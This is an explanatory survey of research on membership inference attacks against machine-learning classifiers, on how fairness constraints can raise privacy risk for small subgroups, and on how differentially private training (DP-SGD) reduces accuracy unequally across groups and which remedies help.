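*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a game that researchers use to measure the risk that an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data. They train a model, then toss a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a new record from the same population. Either record comes with its true label. The attacker queries the model and guesses "member" or "non-member". An attacker who guesses at random is right half the time.

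A crude attack is to guess "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. The attacker is then right about members as often as the model is right on its training data, and wrong about non-members as often as the model is right on new data. The balanced accuracy is therefore

½ × (1 + training accuracy − test accuracy).

If a model is right about 90% of its training records and 80% of new ones, an attacker who sees only whether the model was right about a record can guess whether that record was in the training data with at most 55% accuracy, assuming training and new records are equally likely. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) prove this limit in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*.

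Scores reveal more about the training records. Carlini and colleagues tried the loss-threshold attack against an image classifier. This attack guesses that a record is a "member" of the training data when the model's loss on it is low. It was right 60% of the time, but its success came from recognising non-members. Every guess of "non-member" was correct for the 1% of images with the highest losses, whereas only 48% of the guesses of "member" were correct for the 1% with the lowest losses. A low loss is weak evidence of membership because many images are easy to classify whether or not the model has trained on them.

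The likelihood-ratio attack takes account of how hard each record is. The attacker trains many "shadow models", which imitate the target model, on random samples of similar data. Half of the samples include the record in question. The attacker takes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the record's true label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve. One curve is fitted to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it. The attacker then takes the target model's value and calculates

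Λ = (its likelihood under the "with" curve) / (its likelihood under the "without" curve),

guessing "member" if Λ is high enough.

An attacker can learn more about who was in the training data by setting a separate loss cut-off for each person. For example, a typical loan applicant might have a loss of about 0.1 whether or not the model trained on their record, while an unusual applicant might have a loss of 0.5 if it did and 2.5 if it didn't. With a single cut-off of 0.3, the attacker would always call the first a member and the second a non-member, and so learn nothing about either. With a cut-off of 1.5 for the second applicant, the attacker would classify that person correctly every time.

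An average can hide the improvement. On the image classifier, the likelihood-ratio attack raised balanced accuracy only from 59.4% to 63.8%. But when no more than one non-member in a thousand could be mislabeled as a member, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of the members, while the loss-threshold attack identified almost none. Carlini and colleagues argue for reporting this second measure, since identifying even a few patients with confidence is a serious breach.

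Setting a separate loss cut-off for each subgroup is an easier way to improve the attack. If a model fits one subgroup badly, training records from that subgroup may have higher losses than records from another subgroup that were not used in training, so no single cut-off suits both. Kulynych and colleagues prove that knowing the subgroup never weakens the best possible attacker, but in practice the gain varies. When Carlini and colleagues set a cut-off for each class of image, balanced accuracy did not improve, perhaps because the classes in those datasets are equal in size.

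### How a fairness constraint can cause memorisation

The claim that fairness reduces privacy goes back to Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*. They generated 2,500 synthetic records with two numerical features. A fifth of the records belonged to a minority group, and only a tenth of those had a negative label. They split the data 30 times and trained on half of it each time, so the smallest subgroup had about 25 training records per split.

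They trained small neural networks with and without an equalized odds constraint, which they enforced with exponentiated gradient, the repeated reweighting method described earlier. The table gives the attack's balanced accuracy without the constraint and then with it. The numbers of training records are approximate.

| Subgroup | Training records | One cut-off for everyone | A cut-off per subgroup |
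|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, negative label | 25 | 52.9%, 60.8% | 61.8%, 69.2% |
| Minority, positive label | 225 | 51.8%, 51.6% | 52.4%, 52.5% |
| Majority, negative label | 500 | 51.2%, 51.9% | 52.8%, 53.4% |
| Majority, positive label | 500 | 51.2%, 50.8% | 52.2%, 51.6% |

The fairness constraint greatly increased the privacy risk for the smallest subgroup and hardly changed it for the others. For one record, the attack's accuracy rose from 63% to 93%.

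The reason is that the constraint applies to errors on the training data. Without it, the model correctly classified 50.1% of the smallest subgroup's training records, a much lower share than for people with the same label in the majority. The constraint raised that to 78.8%. But 25 scattered records may not contain a pattern that holds for new people, so the model reached equality partly by memorising them, fitting the individual records instead of a general rule. The largest gap in error rates between the groups fell from 0.373 to 0.001 on the training data, but only from 0.430 to 0.275 on new data, so a lender who checked only the training data would wrongly conclude that the model was fair.

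Another set of runs shows how this creates a privacy risk. The constraint raised the smallest subgroup's training accuracy from 47.8% to 81.2%, but its test accuracy rose only from 41.6% to 53.8%. By the formula above, the crude attack's accuracy would rise from 53.1% to 63.7%, so an attacker could exploit much of the extra leak without using the classifier's scores.

Chang and Shokri chose each cut-off knowing who was a member, in order to approximate the strongest attack. With 25 members and 25 non-members, the best cut-off would be right about 58% of the time on average even if losses carried no information about membership, so the 61.8% without the constraint is not far above chance. Kulynych and colleagues likewise warn that simple use of existing attacks can overstate how much more exposed a small subgroup is. But chance affects both models about equally, so it doesn't explain the rise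 to 69.2%.

The results on real data came from decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. The researchers limited the trees to at most ten questions per person. For each dataset, the table shows the subgroup that the unconstrained model served worst relative to people with the same label in the other group. It again lists the figures without the constraint first, then with it.

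| Dataset and attribute | Subgroup's share of data | Attack accuracy | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 12.0% | 61.1%, 64.4% | 74.3%, 75.2% | 53.3%, 54.6% |
| COMPAS, race | 15.6% | 61.1%, 64.8% | 61.4%, 70.8% | 42.2%, 50.3% |
| COMPAS, sex | 39.9% | 56.9%, 59.1% | 82.5%, 84.4% | 70.6%, 70.8% |
| Law school, race | 2.7% | 71.1%, 81.8% | 43.4%, 54.3% | 10.8%, 11.8% |
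| Law school, sex | 2.5% | 72.4%, 78.8% | 54.2%, 57.1% | 18.0%, 17.8% |

Race in the law school data is the clearest case of memorisation. For one subgroup, the constraint raised training accuracy by 11 points but test accuracy by only one, so these people lost privacy for almost no gain in test accuracy. They belonged to the racial majority, in which negative labels were rare. On COMPAS, the same constraint raised test accuracy by eight points and the attack's accuracy by less than four, which some people might consider an acceptable trade-off.

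The attack works well only if the model is flexible enough to memorise its training records. With trees limited to five questions in a row, the fairness constraint raised the attack's accuracy on the same law school subgroup only from 56.1% to 58.3%. With 15 questions, it raised accuracy from 87.4% to 95.5%, so most of the exposure came from the depth of the tree rather than the constraint.

The privacy risk also depends on which fairness constraint is used. On the synthetic data, equal opportunity left the attack on the smallest subgroup at about 60.5%. Equal opportunity restricts only how the model treats people with positive labels, and this subgroup has negative labels, so the constraint did not require the model to fit them more closely.

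Correcting the outputs after training even reduced the risk, from 63.9% to 55%. Post-processing doesn't retrain the model, so it adds no further memorisation of the training records. But it achieved equalized odds mainly by making decisions worse for the better-served group. Test accuracy for majority-group members with negative labels fell from 84.7% to 47.9%. Anyone who could still obtain the uncorrected scores could also run the original attack.

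### Why a record has more influence in a small group

Membership inference depends on how much one record changes the model. Take a model that predicts the same chance of repayment for everyone in a group, namely the share of that group's n_g training records with a positive label. Including one more person moves the prediction by

(that person's label − the average of the others) / n_g.

With 25 records, one person can change the prediction by up to 4 percentage points. With 500, the most is 0.2.

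Suleymanov and colleagues extend this reasoning to models with many parameters. Let s(x) be the model's score for a person with features x, and let H be the curvature of the average loss over all n training records, which measures how strongly the data hold the parameters in place. A standard approximation says that including record i changes its own score by about

Δ_i ≈ (1/n) × ∇s(x_i) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_i),

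where ∇s is the direction in which the parameters affect the score and ∇ℓ(z_i) is the pull of record i on the parameters during training. Only the total number of records, n, appears here. Group size enters through the curvature, which is a weighted average over the two groups:

H = (n_0/n) H_0 + (n_1/n) H_1.

Suppose the parameters that determine group g's scores depend almost entirely on that group's own records. For those parameters, H is then close to (n_g/n) H_g, and its inverse is (n/n_g) H_g⁻¹. Substituting this cancels n:

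Δ_i ≈ (1/n_g) × ∇s(x_i) · H_g⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_i).

A record in a group a tenth the size therefore has about ten times the influence, other things being equal.

The key assumption is that the groups can be separated. Suleymanov and colleagues give three conditions, any of which is enough: the groups have clearly different features, different parameters serve different groups, or each part of the decision boundary depends mostly on nearby members of one group. Training a separate classifier for each group, the "decoupling" discussed earlier, meets the second condition exactly. If all groups share the same parameters and have similar features, influence scales as 1/n and group size makes no difference. The derivation also assumes small changes and a smooth loss, as in logistic regression. It doesn't strictly apply to decision trees, where one record can change a whole branch, so for trees it gives only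 an intuition.

The same calculation helps explain why fairness methods that reweight records have mixed effects. Giving every record in group g a weight w multiplies each record's pull by w. When the groups are separable, it also multiplies the group's curvature by w, so the weight cancels out. When the groups share parameters, the weight doesn't fully cancel, and each upweighted record has more influence than before. However, a model that fits the group better overall may have less to correct for each record, which reduces influence by making ∇ℓ smaller.

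### How the effect varies by method and model

Suleymanov and colleagues compared five fairness methods on ten dataset variants, one of which was generated using Chang and Shokri's method for synthetic data. They used decision trees, neural networks and random forests (which combine the votes of many trees), and ran three attacks on each subgroup.

| Fairness method | What it changes | Effect on membership inference |
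|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights of training records | Small but fairly steady reductions for trees and neural networks |
| Synthetic records | Balance of outcomes between groups | Reductions on the bank and COMPAS data, but higher risk for some subgroups with neural networks |
| Disparate impact remover | Feature values | Sometimes up, sometimes down |
| Exponentiated gradient | Training procedure | Largest reductions for random forests, poor results for single trees and neural networks |
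| Calibrated equalized odds | Outputs after training | Close to 50%, but with unpredictable losses of accuracy |

The last method shows that a low risk can be misleading. On the synthetic data with a decision tree, it cut accuracy to 5% for people with negative labels in both groups and raised it to 95% for people with positive labels, so the corrected classifier was giving nearly everyone a positive decision. These decisions hardly depend on anyone's record, so they reveal little about who was in the training data, but they are also nearly useless.

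The smallest subgroups were the most exposed under all three attacks, with or without a fairness method. Risk also tended to rise with a model's capacity to fit its data. On the bank data and on MEPS, a survey of medical spending, risk was lowest for neural networks, higher for single trees and highest for random forests. Most of the fairness methods changed overall accuracy by no more than three percentage points, but accuracy for a single subgroup could change by as much as 33 points, so an organisation that looked only at overall figures would miss the larger changes within subgroups.

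### Comparing a fair model with the one it replaced

Tian and colleagues also found that fairness methods can weaken attacks, in their case on neural networks that classify photographs of faces. They trained over 400 models on three datasets, using five fairness methods. In each training set, nine in ten people belonged to one group. Their main method trains the model on blends of examples from different groups, so that its predictions change smoothly between them.

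In a smile-recognition task with gender as the protected attribute, the method cut the equalized odds gap from 21.7 to 5.6 percentage points. It also raised test accuracy from 87.6% to 90.5%, because the test data were balanced and the original model had done badly on the smaller group. The accuracy of a standard membership attack fell from 59.8% to 53.2%.

The fair model was less confident about most of its training images, so their scores looked more like those of new images. When a model has only two classes, their probabilities add up to 1, so the output is effectively a single number and the attack reduces to choosing a cut-off.

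An attacker who has scores from both the original and the fair model can use the change between them to infer who was in the training data. Suppose the fair model gives the true label a probability of 0.80 for each of two people. The original model gave 0.97 for the first, whose training record it had fitted closely, and 0.82 for the second, who was not in the training data. The larger drop indicates that the first person was in the training data. The fairness method tends to lower scores for training records in the larger group and raise them in the smaller one, while scores for new records change less systematically.

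The table shows the results with gender as the protected attribute. Each cell gives the accuracy of the standard attack, then the share of members that a likelihood-ratio attack identified while misclassifying one non-member in a thousand as a member.

| Dataset and prediction | Original model only | Fair model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 59.8%, 0.6% | 53.2%, 0.2% | 60.6%, 1.2% |
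| UTKFace, race | 58.5%, 0.9% | 52.6%, 0.7% | 60.2%, 1.7% |
| FairFace, race | 63.6%, 1.3% | 63.3%, 0.9% | 65.2%, 2.3% |

Using both models raised the attack's average accuracy by less than two percentage points over attacking the original model alone. The privacy loss looks large when compared with attacking the fair model alone, but anyone with both models could already attack the original. The gain over the original model alone was larger with another network design, ResNet18, where accuracy rose from 59.6% to 64.5%. The number of confident identifications also roughly doubled, though from a very low level.

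Attribute inference improved far more. The jump from 47.5% to 75.2% mentioned earlier comes from CelebA, where an attacker could infer gender with 56.5% accuracy from the original model's scores alone. The fair model also retained its information about gender. An attacker could infer gender with 82.9% accuracy from its internal features, which developers can see but ordinary users cannot, almost the same as the 83.4% for the original model.

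An organisation that corrects its model before releasing it therefore avoids this attack, but one that corrects it afterwards may not, because customers could have saved the old scores. Tian and colleagues suggest that an attacker might report a bias and wait for the organisation to fix it. Giving out only yes-or-no decisions, or rounding the scores, limits what an attacker can learn by comparing the two versions, but some uses, such as medical risk assessment, need precise probabilities.

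### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. Tian and colleagues report the attack's accuracy over everyone, and 90% of their training data came from one group. If the attack's accuracy started at 60% for both groups, then fell to 52% for the larger group and rose to 64% for the smaller one, the average would still fall to 53.2%. Their finding that scores rose for the smaller group's training images is compatible with this pattern. Their results are good evidence that a fairness method can protect most people in a dataset, but they don't show that it protects the smallest subgroup, the group Chang and Shokri were worried about.

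The fairness methods also differ in how much they encourage memorisation. Exponentiated gradient pushes the model to equalise errors on the training records, and a flexible model can do this by memorising the hard ones. Blending images makes it harder to fit any single image exactly. Changing the outputs of a finished model adds no memorisation. Like Chang and Shokri, Suleymanov and colleagues found that exponentiated gradient did poorly on privacy when applied to single trees and neural networks. They got good results with random forests, so the earlier finding doesn't extend to every model, but they don't establish why forests are different. Averaging over many trees may reduce each record's influence on the final score.

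*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) finds that different attacks pick out different training records, so a method that stops one attack may leave people exposed to another. Suleymanov and colleagues use a version of the likelihood-ratio attack that fits the two curves to a whole subgroup instead of to each record. This suits comparisons between subgroups, but it makes the attack less able to single out unusual people, who may be most at risk.

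These figures don't measure how often an attacker would succeed in practice. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, retested the likelihood-ratio attack on models whose developers had taken ordinary steps against overfitting. The attacker could not use the target's own training records to set the cut-off, and at most a tenth of the candidate records were in the training data. The attack was considerably weaker under these conditions, and the people it most confidently identified as members often changed when the researchers repeated the training.

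The reliability of an attacker's claim that someone is a member depends heavily on the share of candidates who are members. Suppose an attack is right about 69% of members and 69% of non-members, roughly the level for Chang and Shokri's smallest subgroup under the fairness constraint. If only one candidate in ten is a member, about four out of five people the attacker labels as members are non-members. This offers some reassurance to people in the training data, but less to those whom an attacker wrongly identifies as former patients or defendants.

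Jebreel and Sánchez also found that the attack's success closely tracks the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. A developer can calculate this ratio without running an attack, so comparing the two losses within each subgroup, before and after adding a fairness constraint, should give early warning of the kind of memorisation seen in the law school data.

### Adding differential privacy

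Differential privacy limits membership inference for every record, regardless of the record's group or the fairness method used. Under the limit given earlier, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data can become at most 73% sure at ε = 1. If an attacker could see both the original model and its fairer replacement, the guarantee must cover both training runs, because their privacy budgets add up.

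In experiments, differential privacy usually protects training records much better than it guarantees. With DP-SGD at ε = 0.85, Tian and colleagues cut the accuracy of the two-model membership attack on CelebA from 60.6% to 53.4%, and that of the gender attack from 75.2% to 57.3%. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that differential privacy and two common ways of limiting overfitting all protected minority subgroups more than others, which narrowed the difference in risk between them.

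Suleymanov and colleagues trained private versions of their random forests and neural networks and counted a subgroup as protected if the attack's accuracy was within two percentage points of 50%. On the bank, COMPAS and MEPS data, nearly every subgroup was protected in the main experiments, with or without a fairness method. At ε = 3 and ε = 5, however, white defendants with the favourable label in COMPAS were protected in only one of ten tests of private forests, and the model's accuracy for them fell by up to 49 percentage points.

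The smallest synthetic subgroup did worst. With private forests, it passed one of five tests under the likelihood-ratio attack and none under the other two attacks, and it lost between 14 and 46 points of accuracy. The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence of a problem than the failed tests, which may be due more to the measurement than to the model. For the two threshold attacks, the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the records they were attacking, and with so few records, chance alone would usually push the result above 52%.

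On the real datasets, accuracy depended more on the label than on the demographic group. In the bank data, differential privacy made forests without a fairness method 40 points less accurate for younger customers with the favourable label and 35 points less accurate for older ones, but slightly more accurate for customers of both ages with the unfavourable label. Exponentiated gradient generally made accuracy fall further for people with favourable labels, while reweighing tended to preserve accuracy better for people with unfavourable ones. Most measures of fairness improved under differential privacy, but often only because accuracy had fallen in both groups.

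## How differential privacy affects accuracy for different groups

Differential privacy makes most classifiers less accurate, and the drop in accuracy often differs between groups. If a small minority loses the most accuracy, private training can undo part of the reduction in disparities that a lender achieves by using protected attributes. But researchers have also found cases where the larger or better-served group loses more. These differences arise largely from how DP-SGD, the standard private training method, treats individual records.

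### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks and many simpler models learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the algorithm draws a random batch of training records and computes a gradient for each record. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, each measuring how fast the loss on that record rises as that parameter increases. The algorithm averages the gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction to lower the loss.

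DP-SGD adds two operations. It first "clips" each gradient g_i, which means shortening it if its length exceeds a fixed bound C:

clipped g_i = g_i × min(1, C / length of g_i).

The training algorithm then adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients and divides the result by the batch size. The noise for each parameter is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where C is the clipping limit. Clipping prevents any record from changing the sum by more than C, so noise proportional to C can hide whether a record was in the data. The total privacy budget ε depends on σ, the number of training steps and the share of the data in each batch.

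Suppose a batch contains ten loan records, nine from group 1 and one from group 0, and the model has two parameters. The first parameter matters only for group 1, the second only for group 0. Each record from group 1 has the gradient (1, 0). The model fits group 0 badly, so that group's record has a longer gradient, (0, 9). Ordinary SGD averages these to (0.9, 0.9), so both parameters move equally. With C = 1, clipping shrinks group 0's gradient to (0, 1), and the average becomes (0.9, 0.1).

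With σ = 1.5, the noise in each average has a standard deviation of 0.15, which is a sixth of group 1's contribution but one and a half times group 0's. The parameter for group 0 therefore moves in the wrong direction in about one step out of four, while group 1's parameter almost never does. Raising C to 9 would mean that no gradient is clipped, but the standard deviation of the noise would grow to 1.35 and exceed each group's contribution of 0.9.

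With a fixed ε, longer training does not make a weak group's signal stand out from the noise. Over T steps, a steady signal adds up to T times its one-step size, while random noise with a constant σ partly cancels and grows only in proportion to √T. But a fixed ε allows less privacy loss per step when there are more steps, so σ has to grow roughly with √T. The accumulated noise then also grows roughly in proportion to T.

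Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, express both effects in one formula. In a simplified version of DP-SGD, the expected error in group k's average gradient is at most

C / (ε·b_k) + (1/b_k) × Σ max(0, |g_i| − C),

where b_k is the number of the group's records in the batch and ε is the budget for a single step. The first term comes from noise and the second from clipping. With C = 1 and ε = 1, the limit in the example is 0.11 for group 1 and 9 for group 0.

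### The first evidence of unequal losses

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) were the first to show that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. They trained a network to classify gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. DP-SGD lowered accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones. The test set had the same proportions, so it contained only about 80 darker-skinned faces.

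A second network estimated age from 60,000 photographs. The researchers divided people into 72 subgroups by age, gender and skin colour. The private network tended to be less accurate for smaller subgroups, and accuracy fell most for the subgroups where the ordinary network was already least accurate.

Another experiment classified tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private models with ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99 learned the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the African-American English tweets fell much further than the ordinary model's. The task was rather artificial, because the researchers had added emojis that revealed both sentiment and dialect to about 90% of the tweets. Private training worked poorly without them.

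One experiment separated the effects of clipping and noise using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the number of 8s cut from 5,851 to 500. A batch of 256 images then contained only two or three 8s. Without privacy, the network recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered the figure for 8s to 93%. Using both, at ε = 6.23, lowered it to 77%, while the figure for 2s was still 98%. Noise alone did less harm than the combination because the gradients for 8s were long enough to overcome the noise until clipping shortened them.

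### When the larger or better-served group loses more

Xu and colleagues repeated the digit experiment and then trained logistic regression models on two census datasets to predict income. The results did not follow the same pattern.

| Dataset | Group | Records | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ε = 3.1 | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% |
| | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% |
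| Dutch census, ε = 2.66 | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% |
| | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% |
| Dutch census with fewer women, ε = 3.29 | Men | 30,000 | 83.4% | 74.8% |
| | Women | 10,000 | 70.6% | 46.6% |

On the Adult dataset, men lost more accuracy than women even though they were the larger group. In the full Dutch dataset, the groups were almost equal in size, and private training turned a small accuracy advantage for men into a disadvantage of eight points. When the researchers removed two-thirds of the women from the Dutch data, women lost 24 points of accuracy and men lost less than nine.

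Across these experiments, the group that lost more accuracy had longer gradients. A group can have long gradients because it is small and the model has not learned it well, or because its outcomes are harder to predict. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022), a survey, likewise reports that group size may not be the main factor. It points to how large a group's input values are and how close its members are to the decision boundary, where a small change in the model can reverse a decision.

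Training settings also matter a great deal. On the digits, at nearly the same ε, Xu and colleagues got only 25% of the 8s right with DP-SGD, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues got 77%. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each step, that was a fifth as large. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that changing the learning rate has the same effect as changing the clipping bound. When Xu and colleagues raised the bound from 1 to 5 at the same ε, accuracy on 8s rose to 82%, so most of the loss in their first run came from the settings and was avoidable.

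An earlier study by de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that careful tuning could often remove the disparity altogether. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, using six datasets at ε = 5. When they reused the best settings from non-private training and tuned only the clipping bound, DP-SGD significantly widened the accuracy gap in four datasets. Tuning the private model for accuracy made it more accurate in all six but narrowed the accuracy gap in only three. COMPAS, the reoffending data, was the only dataset where this tuning removed a disparity that DP-SGD had added.

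Whether private training widened the gap between groups also depended on the measure. On the Adult dataset, it widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people. On employment data, it widened the gap in AUC but not in accuracy. Tuning also uses up some privacy, because every trial run learns from the same records and the final choice of settings can reveal something about them. Demelius and colleagues did not include this privacy loss in their ε.

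Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, found that the effect of privacy can depend on the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. In predicting hair colour from photographs of celebrities, adding privacy at ε ≈ 1 to ordinary training widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups from 56 percentage points to 77. Under group-robust training, privacy narrowed the gap from 51 points to 6 but also lowered overall accuracy from 95.3% to 87.3%.

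The researchers attribute this to overfitting. A large network can fit nearly every training record, so no group has a high training loss and the robust method has little to correct. Noise prevents such a close fit, so the method can improve results for the worst-served group on new data as well. They report the same benefit in four of five datasets, but in one of those four, a task that sorts blog posts by topic, the gap narrowed only from 0.078 to 0.077. On a small set of US product reviews, the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, fell from 0.90 to 0.34.

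### Why the direction of the gradient matters

Clipping changes both the length and the direction of the average gradient. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) argues that the change in direction causes most of the harm. A step that is too short still lowers the loss, and a higher learning rate can make up for it. Noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so its errors tend to cancel. But if clipping turns every step away from the direction that would lower one group's loss, the error builds up.

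For a small step, a group's loss falls by the learning rate times the dot product of its own gradient and the batch's average gradient. In the two-parameter example, the unclipped average (0.9, 0.9) lowers group 1's loss by 0.9 and group 0's by 8.1, in units of the learning rate. The clipped average (0.9, 0.1) lowers both by 0.9, so clipping removes eight-ninths of the reduction in group 0's loss and none of the reduction in group 1's. An average with the clipped length but the original direction, about (0.64, 0.64), would lower group 1's loss by 0.64 and group 0's by 5.8.

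Esipova and colleagues ran the same comparison without noise on a version of MNIST with few 8s. A network trained with steps of the wrong length but in the right direction recognised 99.0% of 2s and 93.5% of 8s. A network trained with steps of the right length but in the wrong direction recognised 96.8% of 2s and 84.1% of 8s.

This account explains what clipping does but gives noise a minor role. A more recent theory, from Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, covers both. Much of the earlier mathematics assumed smooth or convex losses, which have a simpler shape than those of real neural networks. Xu and Chen analyse a small network that has to recognise a useful feature next to irrelevant background. They prove an upper limit on each group's test loss, in which the part due to privacy noise is proportional to

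1 / (γ × Λ × F).

Here γ is the group's share of the training data. F is s, the strength of the group's useful feature, divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. Λ = C/(s + r) measures how much of a gradient remains after clipping, where r is the typical size of the background. Unequal losses can therefore come from data imbalance, clipping or differences in how clearly the features indicate the right answer. Halving a group's share of the data doubles this part of the limit.

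Stronger features help only up to a point. The product Λ × F is proportional to s/(s + r), which rises quickly while s is small and then levels off near 1. It levels off because stronger features also produce longer gradients, which DP-SGD clips more. The groups most at risk are therefore those whose useful features are weak relative to the background.

In Xu and Chen's tests at ε = 3, most of the digits that a private network got wrong were badly written. This fits their theory that privacy lowers accuracy on unusual cases even within a well-represented class. Xu and Chen also shrank the object in each image and added padding around it, to make its features weaker. With the most padding, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Shrinking an image removes detail, so an ordinary network would probably lose some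 accuracy too.

### Fine-tuning models trained on public data

Many developers now start from a model that has learned general features from public data, and use private training only to adapt it to sensitive records. This usually makes private models much more accurate because they need fewer noisy training steps, but it does not reliably remove disparities. The 2019 gender classifier started from a pretrained network, and so did the hair-colour classifier in which Hansen and colleagues saw the gap widen to 77 points.

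The benefit also depends on how closely the public data resemble the private data. Xu and Chen prove that their upper bound on the loss after private fine-tuning rises as the public and private features diverge, and that pretraining can do worse than starting from scratch. To test this, they pretrained networks on upright images and then fine-tuned them privately on rotated ones. A large pretrained network reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 43% at 45 degrees, where a smaller network reached 51%.

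These accuracies are not broken down by demographic group, but they suggest a risk for groups that are rare in public data. Pretraining may help these groups less, so their accuracy would depend more on the noisy private stage.

### A limit on the change in fairness

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022) prove in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* that privacy has only a small effect on fairness for simple models with plenty of data. They compare a private model with the best non-private model of the same type.

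Their proof first shows that, with high probability, the noise moves the two models' parameters apart by at most a multiple of √p/(nε), where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training records. It then uses each person's margin, which is the model's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. Moving the parameters by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d, where L depends on the person's features. A decision can therefore change from right to wrong, or the reverse, only if the size of the margin is no more than L × d. By Markov's inequality, the share of a group's members with margins this small is at most d times the group's average of L/|margin|.

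Demographic parity (for yes-or-no labels), equalized odds and equal opportunity can all be written as combinations of accuracies within subgroups, so the same limit carries over to them:

change in group g's fairness ≤ K × χ_g × √p / (nε).

χ_g is large if many people in the relevant subgroups have small margins, and K depends on the shape of the loss and the chosen level of certainty. Doubling either the number of records or ε halves the limit.

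Mangold and colleagues calculated how much private training at ε = 1 could change the demographic parity of logistic regression models. With 99% certainty, the change would be at most 9.8 percentage points for a dataset of 182,339 celebrity photographs described by a few dozen features, and at most 0.26 points for a census dataset with 1.5 million training records. These limits apply to the difference between each group and the whole population, so the gap between two groups could change by more. The researchers' own private models stayed well within the limits.

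This result is consistent with the large drops in accuracy on MNIST. The proof requires a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks lack. Even if the proof had applied, the limit would have been too loose to rule anything out, because the digit network had 431,000 parameters and fewer than 55,000 training images, making its √p/n several hundred times that of the celebrity model. The guarantee is also relative to the best non-private model, so if that model is unfair, a private model close to it will be about as unfair.

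### Remedies within private training

The simplest remedy is to give records from small groups more weight or to sample them more often. Both increase the influence of each of those records, so keeping the same privacy guarantee requires more noise. When Xu and colleagues weighted groups by size on MNIST at ε = 6.55, accuracy fell by 15 points for both 2s and 8s, but overall accuracy fell further than with ordinary DP-SGD. On the full Dutch census data, where the groups were the same size, weighting had no effect. On the version with fewer women, it reversed the disparity, and accuracy fell by 14 points for men and rose by 2.5 points for women.

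Xu and colleagues' own method gives each group a separate clipping bound:

C_k = C_0 × (1 + share of group k's gradients longer than C_0 / share of all gradients longer than C_0).

A group with a larger share of long gradients gets a higher clipping bound, so it keeps more of its influence on the model. The algorithm adds noise to the counts used to calculate these shares, which uses very little of the privacy budget. On the full Dutch dataset at ε = 2.66, the algorithm reduced the accuracy loss from 15.3 to 1.6 percentage points for men and from 4.7 to 0.9 for women.

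Global scaling, which Esipova and colleagues adapted from earlier work, multiplies all the gradients in a batch by the same factor, so their average keeps its direction. The factor is C/Z, where Z is meant to exceed the length of the longest gradient. In the two-parameter example, Z = 9 gives an average of (0.1, 0.1). Both groups then affect the average equally, but the noise of 0.15 is larger than this average at any one step, so the method relies on errors cancelling over many steps. The adaptive version adjusts Z during training and clips the few gradients that exceed Z.

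The table compares these methods at the same or nearly the same ε. The CelebA task is to classify gender from photographs, and the groups are people without and with glasses. "Difference" is the gap, in percentage points, between how much accuracy each group loses compared with the non-private model.

| Method | MNIST, ε = 5.90: 2s, 8s | Difference | CelebA, ε = 2.49: without, with glasses | Difference |
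|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.0%, 84.3% | – | 95.8%, 89.7% | – |
| DP-SGD | 89.0%, 26.3% | 48.9 | 86.5%, 74.0% | 6.4 |
| Group-specific clipping | 89.5%, 59.3% | 16.4 | 91.8%, 79.7% | 6.0 |
| Global scaling | 90.6%, 62.0% | 14.8 | 93.1%, 82.5% | 4.5 |
| Adaptive global scaling | 92.0%, 65.5% | 12.8 | 94.2%, 84.5% | 3.6 |

Every remedy improved accuracy for both groups, so none made results fairer by making the better-served group worse off. Adaptive scaling did best, but the size of its lead over the other methods may depend on the settings. Group-specific clipping lowered accuracy on 8s by 25 points in this comparison, but by only 4.3 points in Xu and colleagues' own test, which used a slightly higher ε.

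Demelius and colleagues later compared adaptive scaling with ordinary DP-SGD over many settings. With tuning, adaptive scaling significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of six datasets, CelebA and MNIST. It seldom made accuracy or fairness worse, so it is a reasonable choice, but it does not reliably reduce the gap.

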